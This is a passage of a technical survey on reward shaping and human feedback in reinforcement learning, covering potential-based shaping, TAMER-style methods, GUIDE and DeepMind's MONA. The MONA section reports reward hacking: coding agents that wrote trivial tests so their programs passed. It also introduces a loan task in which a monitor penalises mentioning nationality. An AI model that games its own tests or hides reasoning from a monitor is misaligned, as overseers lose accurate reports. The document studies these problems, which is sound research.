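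F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. The potential function φ gives every state a number, such as the negative of its distance from the goal. Adding the extra reward does not change which policies are best.

The proof depends on a cancellation. Over T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

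Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards 0 and only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does.

Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, and φ is minus the distance in tens of metres. One lap of a circle takes it to 80, 100 and 120 metres from the goal and then back to 100.

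| Part of the lap | Reward for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 80 m | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 80 m to 100 m | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 100 m to 120 m | 0 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 120 m to 100 m | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Return from the lap | 4 | 0 | 3.44 |

At γ = 1, the lap adds no shaping reward, but at γ = 0.9 it adds 3.44. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against saying that loops earn no shaping reward, because the theorem only rules out an advantage from looping. The old problem does not return here, since circling forever, staying in one place and riding straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, all have a shaping return of 10. The choice among them therefore depends on the environment reward.

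Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. A designer who knows more about a particular task may be able to use another form.

### What a good potential does

The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor with a goal worth 1, γ = 0.9 and an agent four steps away, the best returns are 0.73 from the agent's present cell, 0.81 from one step nearer and 0.66 from one step further away. Using these as potentials, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.73 = 0 for a step towards the goal and 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.73 = −0.14 for a step away, so even a fully myopic agent could choose correctly.

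A good potential can therefore partly replace a high discount factor. A designer who knew the ideal potentials would already have solved the task, but rough ones can help too.

In 2003, Wiewiora found another way to describe the effect. According to Bahrpeyma, shaping a simple Q-learning agent with φ is equivalent to starting all its Q-values in each state at φ(s) and leaving the reward unchanged. This holds when the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action, and when adding the same number to all the values in a state doesn't change which action it chooses. So a potential over states gives the agent a head start, but initially raises the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

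### Conditions on the guarantee

The γ in the shaping reward must equal the agent's discount factor, and the potentials must be bounded. In an episodic task, the last potential does not cancel, so the designer normally sets φ to 0 in every absorbing state.

Suppose a maze has two exits, and the environment gives a reward of 5 for leaving by the first and 4 for leaving by the second. If φ is 0 at the first exit and 3 at the second, then at γ = 1 the shaped totals are 5 and 7, each minus the same starting potential, so the agent takes the wrong exit. A program that learns φ from data won't necessarily learn the value 0 for endings, so the designer has to set φ to 0 there.

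At γ = 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. Knox and Stone note that mountain car violates this assumption because the car can stay in the valley forever. The violation is probably harmless, because each step gives a reward of −1. A policy that never finishes therefore has a return of negative infinity, and a bounded potential can't change that.

The theorem does not help when a trainer supplies the only reward, because there is no environment reward whose best policy shaping could preserve.

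### Why a trainer's reward makes a poor potential

A potential assigns values to states, but a trainer mostly compares actions. For example, she can tell the mountain car to accelerate left from where it is. To express this as a potential, she would have to say how much better it is to be slightly further left and moving slightly faster in that direction.

Knox and Stone tried to get around this with shaping by state, which used the highest Ĥ in each state as the potential. It had the least influence of their eight methods.

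Their formula also left out γ, so it matches the theorem exactly only when γ = 1, but they had tuned the agent's discount factor along with its other settings. This omission can't explain why the method had so little effect. Taking the highest Ĥ in each state discards the identity of the action that earned it, which is the information the trainer meant to give.

### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in 2003. In their look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

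F = γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. A designer can now give a high potential to accelerating left in a particular state, but the formula then has an awkward effect. Suppose that action has a potential of 1, everything else has 0, and γ is 1. Taking the recommended action earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent receives a punishment for following the advice.

The agent has to correct for this by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + φ(s, a). The punishment lowers the learned Q-value of the recommended action by 1, and adding φ back restores it. The advice influences the agent at the start, when the Q-values are still 0, and the correction preserves the best policy once the Q-values are accurate.

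This is almost the same as Q augmentation, which adds βĤ to the Q-values both when the agent chooses and when it learns. The error in Q augmentation's update is

R + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

Moving the two human terms next to R gives R + γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a), which is the environment reward plus look-ahead advice with φ = βĤ. Knox and Stone state that the two methods are equivalent when there are finitely many states and actions and adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change how the agent chooses actions.

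So one of the better methods in their comparison was potential-based, or very nearly so, but action biasing and control sharing still outperformed it. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will learn it quickly.

### Learning a potential from any reward

People who give advice usually know which actions they want to reward, but finding potentials that produce those rewards takes extra work. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) had a program find these potentials.

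Let R_A(s, a) be the reward the adviser wants to give. The program learns φ in the same way as a Q-function, but from the negated advice, −R_A. Once φ has settled, it satisfies on average

φ(s, a) = −R_A(s, a) + γφ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a) = R_A(s, a). The left side is look-ahead advice, so the potential-based reward matches the advice on average.

φ keeps changing while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials over states can change without affecting the best policy, provided that the program uses the value each potential had when the agent visited the state. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended the argument to actions and concluded that if φ starts at 0, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value without any correction.

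The researchers first tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The environment gave a positive reward at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The advice gave 1 for each step right or down, toward the goal, and 0 for each step left or up. When they added this advice directly to the environment reward, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop of moves that kept earning reward. With the learned potential, the agent learned much faster than one without advice.

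In the second test, cart pole, the environment reward penalised dropping the pole, and the advice gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An episode ended successfully after 10,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of each run, first with each method's best discount factor and then with γ = 0.8 for all methods.

| Method | Best γ | Steps at best γ | Steps at γ = 0.8 |
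|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly did little harm here because the task requires a loop that keeps the pole up. But adding advice this way can still change which policy is best. An agent that holds the pole exactly upright earns no advice reward, so an agent that lets the pole lean and keeps correcting it earns more.

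The learned potential did best at a discount factor γ of 0.4, which leaves a reward ten steps away with about 0.01% of its value. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the agent needing to look ahead less, because it can tell at once from the shaped reward whether it is doing well, and to φ being easier to learn when γ is low. The same γ applied to the environment reward and the advice, so the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

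Programs gave the advice in both tests. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues then built a demonstration in which people could advise a Mario-playing agent while it learned. The demonstration also used potential-based shaping and let visitors compare the agent with one that received no advice.

### Where the guarantee fails

The 2015 method is meant to make the shaping reward match the advice on average and to leave the best policy unchanged, but these goals seem incompatible. If the shaping reward matches the advice on average, the agent in effect learns from the sum of environment reward and advice. Such a sum led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, so it can't always leave the best policy unchanged.

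Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. At time t, the shaped Q-value of an action differs from its true Q-value by the current potential:

shaped Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) − φ_t(s, a)

Harutyunyan and colleagues used the initial potential, φ₀ = 0, which is right for the first action the agent ever takes. For later actions, the shaped values contain the advice, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value may follow bad advice forever.

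The 2015 experiments could not reveal this because their advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues built a counterexample on a 2-by-2 grid, where the environment gave 1 for reaching the goal, the advice gave 1 for each move away from it, and γ was 0.3. Once φ has settled, entering the goal is worth 1 to an agent next to it. Stepping away and back forever earns advice of 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, so the loop is worth more than the goal even at this low discount factor.

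In their experiment, the agent failed to settle on the shortest route, and raising the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help. When they added the current potential back to each Q-value before the agent chose, it found the best policy despite the bad advice.

With good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, because positive advice makes φ more and more negative. A recommended action's Q-value may still reflect shaping from when its potential was −0.4, although the potential has since dropped to −0.6. The shaping added 0.4 but the correction subtracts 0.6, so the action is valued 0.2 lower than it would be without advice. Once the Q-values and φ converge, the two amounts cancel and the advice has no influence.

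### Moving the advice to the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues therefore stopped adding advice to the reward. Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns Q from environment reward alone and learns φ separately, as before. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξφ(s, a)

Since φ sums the negated advice, −φ is the return the agent can expect from the advice. The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches 0 after C episodes. From then on the agent relies only on its Q-values, whose updates never included the advice.

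PIES found the best policy on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without any. The gain was slight on the small grid and clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and cart pole. But the researchers picked C to suit the advice. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, and a designer seldom knows beforehand which kind a trainer will give. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that an agent with a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice or drop good advice too soon.

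PIES closely resembles action biasing, which Knox and Stone had tested ten years earlier.

| | Action biasing | PIES |
|---|---|---|
| Added to Q when the agent chooses | βĤ(s, a), the predicted reward for this action | −ξφ(s, a), the expected return from advice |
| Discount factor for advice | 0 | The same as for environment reward |
| Change in weight after each episode | Multiplied by 0.98 | Reduced by 1/C until it reaches 0 |

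Action biasing and PIES both keep advice out of the Q-values and let its influence fade. They therefore leave the best policy unchanged in the long run without relying on the theorem about potentials, as long as the agent keeps trying all its actions often enough to learn their true values.

They differ mainly in how they discount advice. Behboudian and colleagues consider PIES more general because it accounts for the long-term consequences of following advice. This could help when advice is rare, since the agent can head for a place where it expects approval. But when the trainer praises often, looking ahead this way also brings back the problem with positive circuits.

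In the earlier example, a trainer gives 5 for entering the goal, −0.5 for stepping back and 1 for stepping forward again. Action biasing favours the goal because 5 is higher than −0.5. At γ = 0.99, a PIES agent that has learned the value of the loop favours stepping back, which it values at 24.6. While ξ is close to 1, the agent will enter the goal only if the Q-value of doing so is almost 20 higher than that of stepping back. The problem disappears when ξ reaches 0, but as with β in reward shaping, ξ reaches 0 only if episodes keep ending.

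Behboudian and colleagues didn't compare PIES with action biasing, so their results don't show whether looking ahead in the advice helps. Their advice also came from fixed rules, but a human trainer may be inconsistent or change her standards.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential learned from a live trainer changes whenever she gives feedback. The result for changing potentials allows this, but Bahrpeyma points out a difficulty for agents that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, as many modern ones do. If the program stores the potential of the first state in a step and later recalculates only the second with an updated model, the two potentials no longer belong to the same sequence. The potentials in the sum then no longer cancel, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

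Recalculating both potentials with the current model restores the correct form. However, the shaped reward then changes with each model update, so the agent is learning a series of slightly different tasks. These tasks all have the same best policy, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent will find it.

Forbes and colleagues (2024) try to keep almost any bonus in an episodic task from changing the best policy. The program must take the bonus back before the episode ends and adjust the amount for the delay. At γ = 0.9, it cancels a bonus of 1 by subtracting 1/0.81, or about 1.23, two steps later, so the two have a combined present value of 0. In principle, a designer could treat praise this way, and an agent that repeated a loop to collect praise would then gain nothing overall from it.

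In 2025 the same group proposed a method that also works in continuing tasks. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust each bonus, so that an action with a lower expected environment return never looks better than the best one. Bahrpeyma reports that it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game, where earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without shaping. The group developed these methods for exploration bonuses computed by a program, and a trainer's reward is harder to predict.

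Adding a constant to every potential should make no difference to what an agent learns, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked in agents that use neural networks.

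## Combining human and environment reward in deep reinforcement learning

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent described each placement with 22 features that a researcher had chosen. An agent that learns from the screen image receives tens of thousands of pixel values, and a weighted sum of pixels is a poor predictor of a person's approval. From 2017, researchers replaced the small, hand-chosen feature sets with deep neural networks, which learn their own features from data. They again had to choose whether the agent should consider future human reward, and whether to add human reward to the environment reward or keep the two separate.

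### Learning approval from images

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for Ĥ and kept TAMER's γ of 0, again without environment reward. The agent's input was the two latest screens of the Atari game Bowling, or 51,200 pixel values. Such a network normally needs far more examples than one person can give, so the researchers first trained part of it, without human feedback, to compress the screens into 100 numbers. The program also stored every signal from the trainer and learned from it repeatedly.

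Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

In Bowling, trainers mostly waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, before giving feedback. Deep TAMER could still learn from this feedback because it applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, about 76 time steps. This wide window connected the fallen pins with the throw, which is part of what a high discount factor would do.

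### Two networks and a weighted sum

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, brought environment reward back in. Their agent has two separate networks. A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns Q-values from environment reward by Q-learning, and a second network learns Ĥ from human feedback as in Deep TAMER. The agent chooses the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

where α_q and α_h are the weights on the two networks. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out, this is action biasing with neural networks. The agent is therefore fully myopic about human reward. Arakawa and colleagues don't report which γ they used for environment reward.

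Both weights start at 1. The program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. Suppose the Q-values slightly favour a step away from the goal (0.15 against 0.10), while Ĥ is 0.6 for a step towards it and −0.5 for a step away.

| Steps since training began | α_h | Score, towards the goal | Score, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
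| 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If neither network changed, the agent would stop following the person after about 31,000 steps. By then it should have better Q-values of its own.

Because the weight decays at every step, the trainer loses the most influence per episode when the agent is doing badly. An episode that runs to the limit of 1,000 steps reduces her weight by about 10%, while one that reaches the goal in five steps reduces it by 0.05%. Knox and Stone's eligibility module avoids this by tying the weight to where and when the trainer has been active, but DQN-TAMER doesn't use it.

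### Late, missing and mistaken feedback

Arakawa and colleagues tested how the agent would cope with the feedback that people are likely to give, mostly using a program in place of a human trainer. In an 8-by-8 maze, the agent started five steps from the goal, lost 0.01 per step and gained 1 on arrival. The program gave 1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and −1 for any other move. In a harder task, Taxi, the agent had to fetch a passenger and then drive to a destination, so the right direction changed after the pickup.

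They compared DQN-TAMER with a DQN that had no feedback, with Deep TAMER, and with a DQN that used reward shaping.

| Simulated difficulty | What the program did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gave feedback 0, 1 or 2 steps late | Reward shaping lost its advantage over the plain DQN |
| Missing feedback | Responded to only some of the steps | Every agent that used feedback did worse, Deep TAMER especially |
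| Trainer leaves | Stopped after 30 episodes | Deep TAMER stagnated and DQN-TAMER kept improving |

DQN-TAMER did best overall. It again beat the plain DQN and Deep TAMER in a shorter workshop version, where Arakawa and colleagues combined all three difficulties in the maze, with feedback on only 20% of steps.

A real person took part only in a demonstration of mistaken feedback. A small robot car learned to get through a physical maze while a camera filmed the person's face. The program counted a happy expression as 1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1, but it gave about 15% of expressions the wrong sign. The car still learned the route, but the demonstration had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the errors harmed learning.

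The simulated tests partly retest Knox and Stone's 2012 finding that human feedback works better when it influences the choice of action than when it changes the reward, and the results agree with it. However, some of the difference between the agents when feedback was delayed may come from how they assigned credit. DQN-TAMER spread each signal over the last three steps to allow for delay, whereas the reward-shaping agent seems to have credited it to the step on which it arrived.

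The simulated trainer was also unusually favorable to reward shaping. Any loop returns the agent to the same distance from the goal, so the loop's rewards of 1 can't outnumber its rewards of −1, and the loop can't be a positive circuit. Real trainers often give such loops a positive total reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* argues more generally that a rule based on distance lacks the biases and shifts of human feedback.

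### FRESH: a bonus for the approved action

Two years later, *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) returned to reward shaping. It cites Knox and Stone's 2010 and 2012 comparisons but does not test action biasing or control sharing.

In FRESH, a person reviews replays of the agent's games, slowed down if necessary, instead of responding live. She marks actions and game states as good or bad, and can skip anything she isn't sure about. A network learns to predict which action she would consider best and whether she would call a state good. The agent then learns from

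environment reward + 0.2 × (1 if it took the predicted best action) + 0.1 × (1 if the new state is good)

The network makes ten separate predictions, and the program withholds a bonus when they differ too much. The two weights stay constant throughout training. The agent discounts the bonuses and the game score by the same γ, but Xiao and colleagues don't state its value.

The researchers averaged five runs on each of two Atari games that standard algorithms play badly. In Bowling, FRESH scored 187, which is 21.4% above a human expert, compared with 70.5 for an improved DQN. Deep TAMER had already reached about 180 without using the game score, so environment reward added little there. In Skiing, FRESH matched the expert's −4,400 and beat an agent that followed the feedback network alone.

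Early in training, FRESH agents sometimes went in circles, as the account of positive circuits predicts. Generous feedback was not the cause, since the operator was mostly watching a poor player and marked about five things bad for every one she marked good. But the formula adds a bonus for approval and no penalty for disapproval, so the human term can never be negative. At γ = 0.99, collecting both bonuses forever has a return of 30, while the program caps any single environment reward at 1.

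Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next. The penalty worked in these two games, but it would not apply to a loop that passes through visibly different states. They suggest converting the bonuses to potential-based rewards as future work.

They also trained the feedback network on one kind of label at a time. Action labels alone worked almost as well as both kinds together, but state labels alone failed. This fits Knox and Stone's experiments, where shaping by state also did poorly, though here the person had been asked directly to judge states.

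### GUIDE: fifty trainers and a discount factor of 0.99

Most studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. Trainers continuously rated the agent's performance by moving a mouse pointer up and down a window. The program converted the pointer's position to a number from −1 to 1, shifted it back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, and added it to the environment reward at full weight. The agent learned from the sum with γ = 0.99, so it discounted future human reward as little as future environment reward.

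The agent learned using DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous actions, such as a direction of travel. Its three tasks, all with images as input, were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and hide-and-seek against a scripted opponent.

In GUIDE, a person gave feedback for ten minutes while a second network learned to predict it. The person then left, and the network supplied the human part of the reward for another ten minutes. This makes the human signal permanent, so the agent keeps maximising predicted feedback, whereas DQN-TAMER reduces the person's influence until only environment reward matters.

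In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the other two tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG without a trainer, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions by up to 40 percentage points. The 15 trainers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, produced better agents than the average trainer. An agent that learned from a dense reward written by experts served as an approximate upper limit.

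These results seem to contradict the earlier warnings about summing human reward at a high discount factor. The environment reward may explain why the agents did not get stuck. In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, it takes away 1 at every step and gives 10 for success. A trainer can give at most 1, so the total reward for any step before the goal is never positive, which makes a positive circuit impossible.

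Without the −1 penalty, an agent could have earned more by wandering than by finding the treasure. An episode lasts at most 15 seconds, or about 30 decisions. If a trainer's feedback averaged 0.5, wandering for the whole episode would have a return of about 13 at γ = 0.99, compared with 10 for finding the treasure at once. This can't happen in Bowling because every game has ten rolls. Zhang and colleagues describe the −1 only as a time penalty, but agents might stall if a designer used the method on a task without one.

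GUIDE's comparisons don't test the 2012 finding. The Deep TAMER agent was myopic and had no access to environment reward, so its lower success rate could come from either difference. The study also didn't include an agent that used feedback only to choose actions. A designer could build one with DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose actions with high values. The first would learn from environment reward alone, and the actor would learn to maximise Q + βĤ. Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to combine environment reward with feedback that serves directly as an action's value, but they don't cite Knox and Stone's work on doing so.

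### Pref-GUIDE: a better stand-in for the trainer

GUIDE's second network relies on a trainer scoring similar behaviour similarly throughout. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found in the recordings from GUIDE's 50 trainers that nearly identical clips often received very different scores at different times. They suggest that a trainer may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. If a trainer gives the same behaviour 0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, a network trained to predict scores learns to predict about 0.2, which matches neither score.

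Ji and Chen kept GUIDE's live phase and changed only what happens after the person leaves. Their program compares scores within five-second windows, during which the person's standards have little time to change. Each window holds ten scores, which give 45 pairs. For each pair, the program marks the clip with the higher score as preferred, or records a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. On a scale from −1 to 1, 0.50 and 0.55 are a tie, but 0.50 beats 0.20. A network then learns a reward function from these comparisons, as in Christiano and colleagues' work.

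In a second version, the 50 trainers' networks vote on each pair of clips, and the label is the share of votes for the first clip. If 40 networks vote for the first clip and 10 for the second, the label is 0.8. A final network then learns from these labels.

| Source of reward after the person leaves | 15 highest-scoring trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one trainer | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure task |
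| Votes from all trainers' networks | Best | Best |

With voting, the agents even outperformed those trained on the experts' dense reward in the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one network worked less well in these two tasks, probably because similar clips then had conflicting labels.

Voting is suitable when everyone shares a goal defined by the environment reward. It would be less suitable for a trainer with her own idea of the task, since 49 other people could outvote her.

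The agents continued from GUIDE's saved agents, which had learned with γ = 0.99, and again treated predicted feedback as reward. But comparing clips of equal length determines the reward function only up to an added constant, so predicted praise may not stay below the step penalty. There is no sign in the results that this caused problems. Ji and Chen compared ways of learning the reward but did not vary where the agent used it, so they did not retest the 2012 finding either.

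### Changing Q-values or changing reward

The study closest to a retest, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, July 2026), used brain activity instead of deliberate feedback. The researchers took recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm as it picked up and placed a cube. A sensor had measured blood flow in their brains with near-infrared light. A program used the recordings to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was, and the researchers fed that estimate into a DDPG agent at different points.

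| Where the brain signal entered | Result, compared with the same data and no brain signal |
|---|---|
| The Q-values that the agent learns towards | Clearly better |
| The choice of which past experiences to learn from | Slightly better |
| The reward | Little or no improvement |
| All three | Clearly better |

When the researchers added noise to the estimates, the gain from changing the Q-values shrank, which suggests that the brain signal caused the gain. They think changing the Q-values did best because it affects the policy most directly. Knox and Stone explain their own ranking in a similar way.

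The experiment supports only the lower part of that ranking, where Q augmentation is above reward shaping. It had no equivalent of action biasing, and prerecorded data can't provide one, because the robot had already chosen its actions when the recordings were made. Each condition had five runs. The program had also learned to recognise actions that a near-optimal policy would take, and the participants may have judged those actions differently.

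*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* found that reward shaping can help. The agent received an extra reward of 0.5 minus the estimated probability that a person would see its action as a mistake, multiplied by a weight. The estimates came from brain recordings of twelve people. The robot's success rate was 22% without this reward and 37% at the best weight, 0.3, but only 14% at 0.5, and results varied widely at every setting. One possible reason for the difference from Santaniello and colleagues' result is that their baseline already used a technique that turns failed attempts into useful examples, so extra reward had less to add.

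The table shows how the main systems treat human feedback and whether each study compared using it in action selection with using it as reward.

| System | γ for human feedback | Weight over time | Compared the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-TAMER | 0 | Multiplied by 0.9999 per step | Yes, with simulated feedback |
| FRESH | Same as environment reward; value not stated | Constant | No |
| GUIDE | 0.99 | Constant; a network replaces the person | No |
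| Pref-GUIDE | 0.99, as in GUIDE | Constant; uses a different network | No |

Bahrpeyma considers the central theoretical contribution of work on live human training to be the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary environment reward. Researchers have nevertheless continued to add the two. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) combined environment reward with a weighted human reward, this time learned from people's comparisons and their reasons for them. Its baseline used environment reward alone.

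### Taking over instead of giving a score

In much of the 2026 work on physical robots, a person influences the choice of action by taking the controls. For example, *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a robot that learns to install windows. The robot receives a reward only at the end of an attempt, and if it explores alone, it soon jams the window in a position it can't recover from. An experienced installer therefore demonstrates the task first and steps in occasionally while the robot practises.

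This resembles control sharing, with a live person in place of Ĥ. In *EvoHIL* (2026), people also confirm when the robot has succeeded, and a network learns the task reward from their confirmations. The program stores this reward with each step and uses it to learn Q-values, without adding a human bonus.

When a person takes over from the robot instead of praising it, there is no praise to add up, but a high discount factor causes a different problem. Suppose a robot starts to push a part in crookedly, and a person takes over and completes the job 30 steps later. At γ = 0.99, a success worth 1 gives the robot's last bad push a return of about 0.74, although the attempt would have failed without help. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies this as a cause of inflated Q-values. It proposes finding the poor actions before the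 takeover and lowering their values.

Someone also has to watch the robot the whole time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this a "human bottleneck" because fatigue and cost limit how long training can last. Its system, AutoSERL, automates the corrections so nobody needs to be present.

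## MONA: short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Knox and Stone set γ to 0 because of the kind of reward people give. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead chose a short horizon for safety, to keep agents from learning plans that their overseers would not endorse. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent learns only from the reward for its present step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. The overseer can be a person or a program.

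### Undesired plans that earn high reward

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The bicycle agent that rode in circles is an example. Its designers could see the problem and change the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate well enough to notice anything wrong.

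Some reward hacking takes only one step, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that earn the high reward only together. It can be harder to catch, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and because a long plan can lead to situations that people have never judged.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is graded on whether it passes those tests. The reward for writing correct tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for passing them.

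| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.79 | 1.08 |

An agent that maximises the total reward writes easy tests, while one that considers only the reward for the tests writes thorough ones, even if nobody has realised what easy tests make possible. Lowering the discount factor would prevent the problem here only if γ were below about 0.033, because the later gain of 0.30 is 30 times the immediate loss of 0.01.

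### The training objective

Under MONA, the agent should choose the action a in state s with the highest

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so this is the same as setting γ to 0. In practice, the program splits each recorded episode into single steps and trains on each as if it were a whole episode.

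Approval can provide the foresight that short-horizon training lacks. If r^A is the return an expert could expect from the next state, then r^I + r^A is the action's Q-value under the expert's policy. The agent picks the best action as if the expert will take over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this perfectly earns at least as high a return as the expert, and the highest possible return if the expert's policy is optimal.

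TAMER also relies on human judgement for foresight, not on the agent's sum of future reward. Knox and Stone argued that a trainer's feedback resembles a Q-value, and MONA's objective is a Q-value when the approval is an expert's expected return. But TAMER's agent is myopic because a far-sighted one may collect praise and never finish the task, while MONA's is myopic because a far-sighted one may score very well by means the overseer does not understand. MONA's approval also must not depend on how the agent's plan turns out, whereas Deep TAMER's trainers could wait to see how many pins fell before judging a throw. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2012 work on discounting as related research that does not focus on reward hacking, but they don't name TAMER or make this comparison.

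A designer can also extend the horizon to M steps. The agent then adds up the immediate rewards within the horizon and relies on approval for everything beyond it. With a ten-step horizon, a reward 20 steps away has no weight, whereas discounting at γ = 0.9 would give it a weight of 0.12.

### Writing tests and then the program

The first experiment used the coding task, with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

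The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

The experiment compared ten agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten trained with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also influenced how the agent learned to write tests. These agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, they wrote trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem.

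In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's authors, why a myopic agent wouldn't write easy tests too, since they are just as correct. Lindner replied that MONA gives the agent no incentive to move towards them, and that the rater probably favours broader tests despite its instructions. The team did not try a rater that scored correctness alone, so the result may depend on this slight preference.

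### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second experiment, the same model read an invented loan application and summarised it. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the difference between income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

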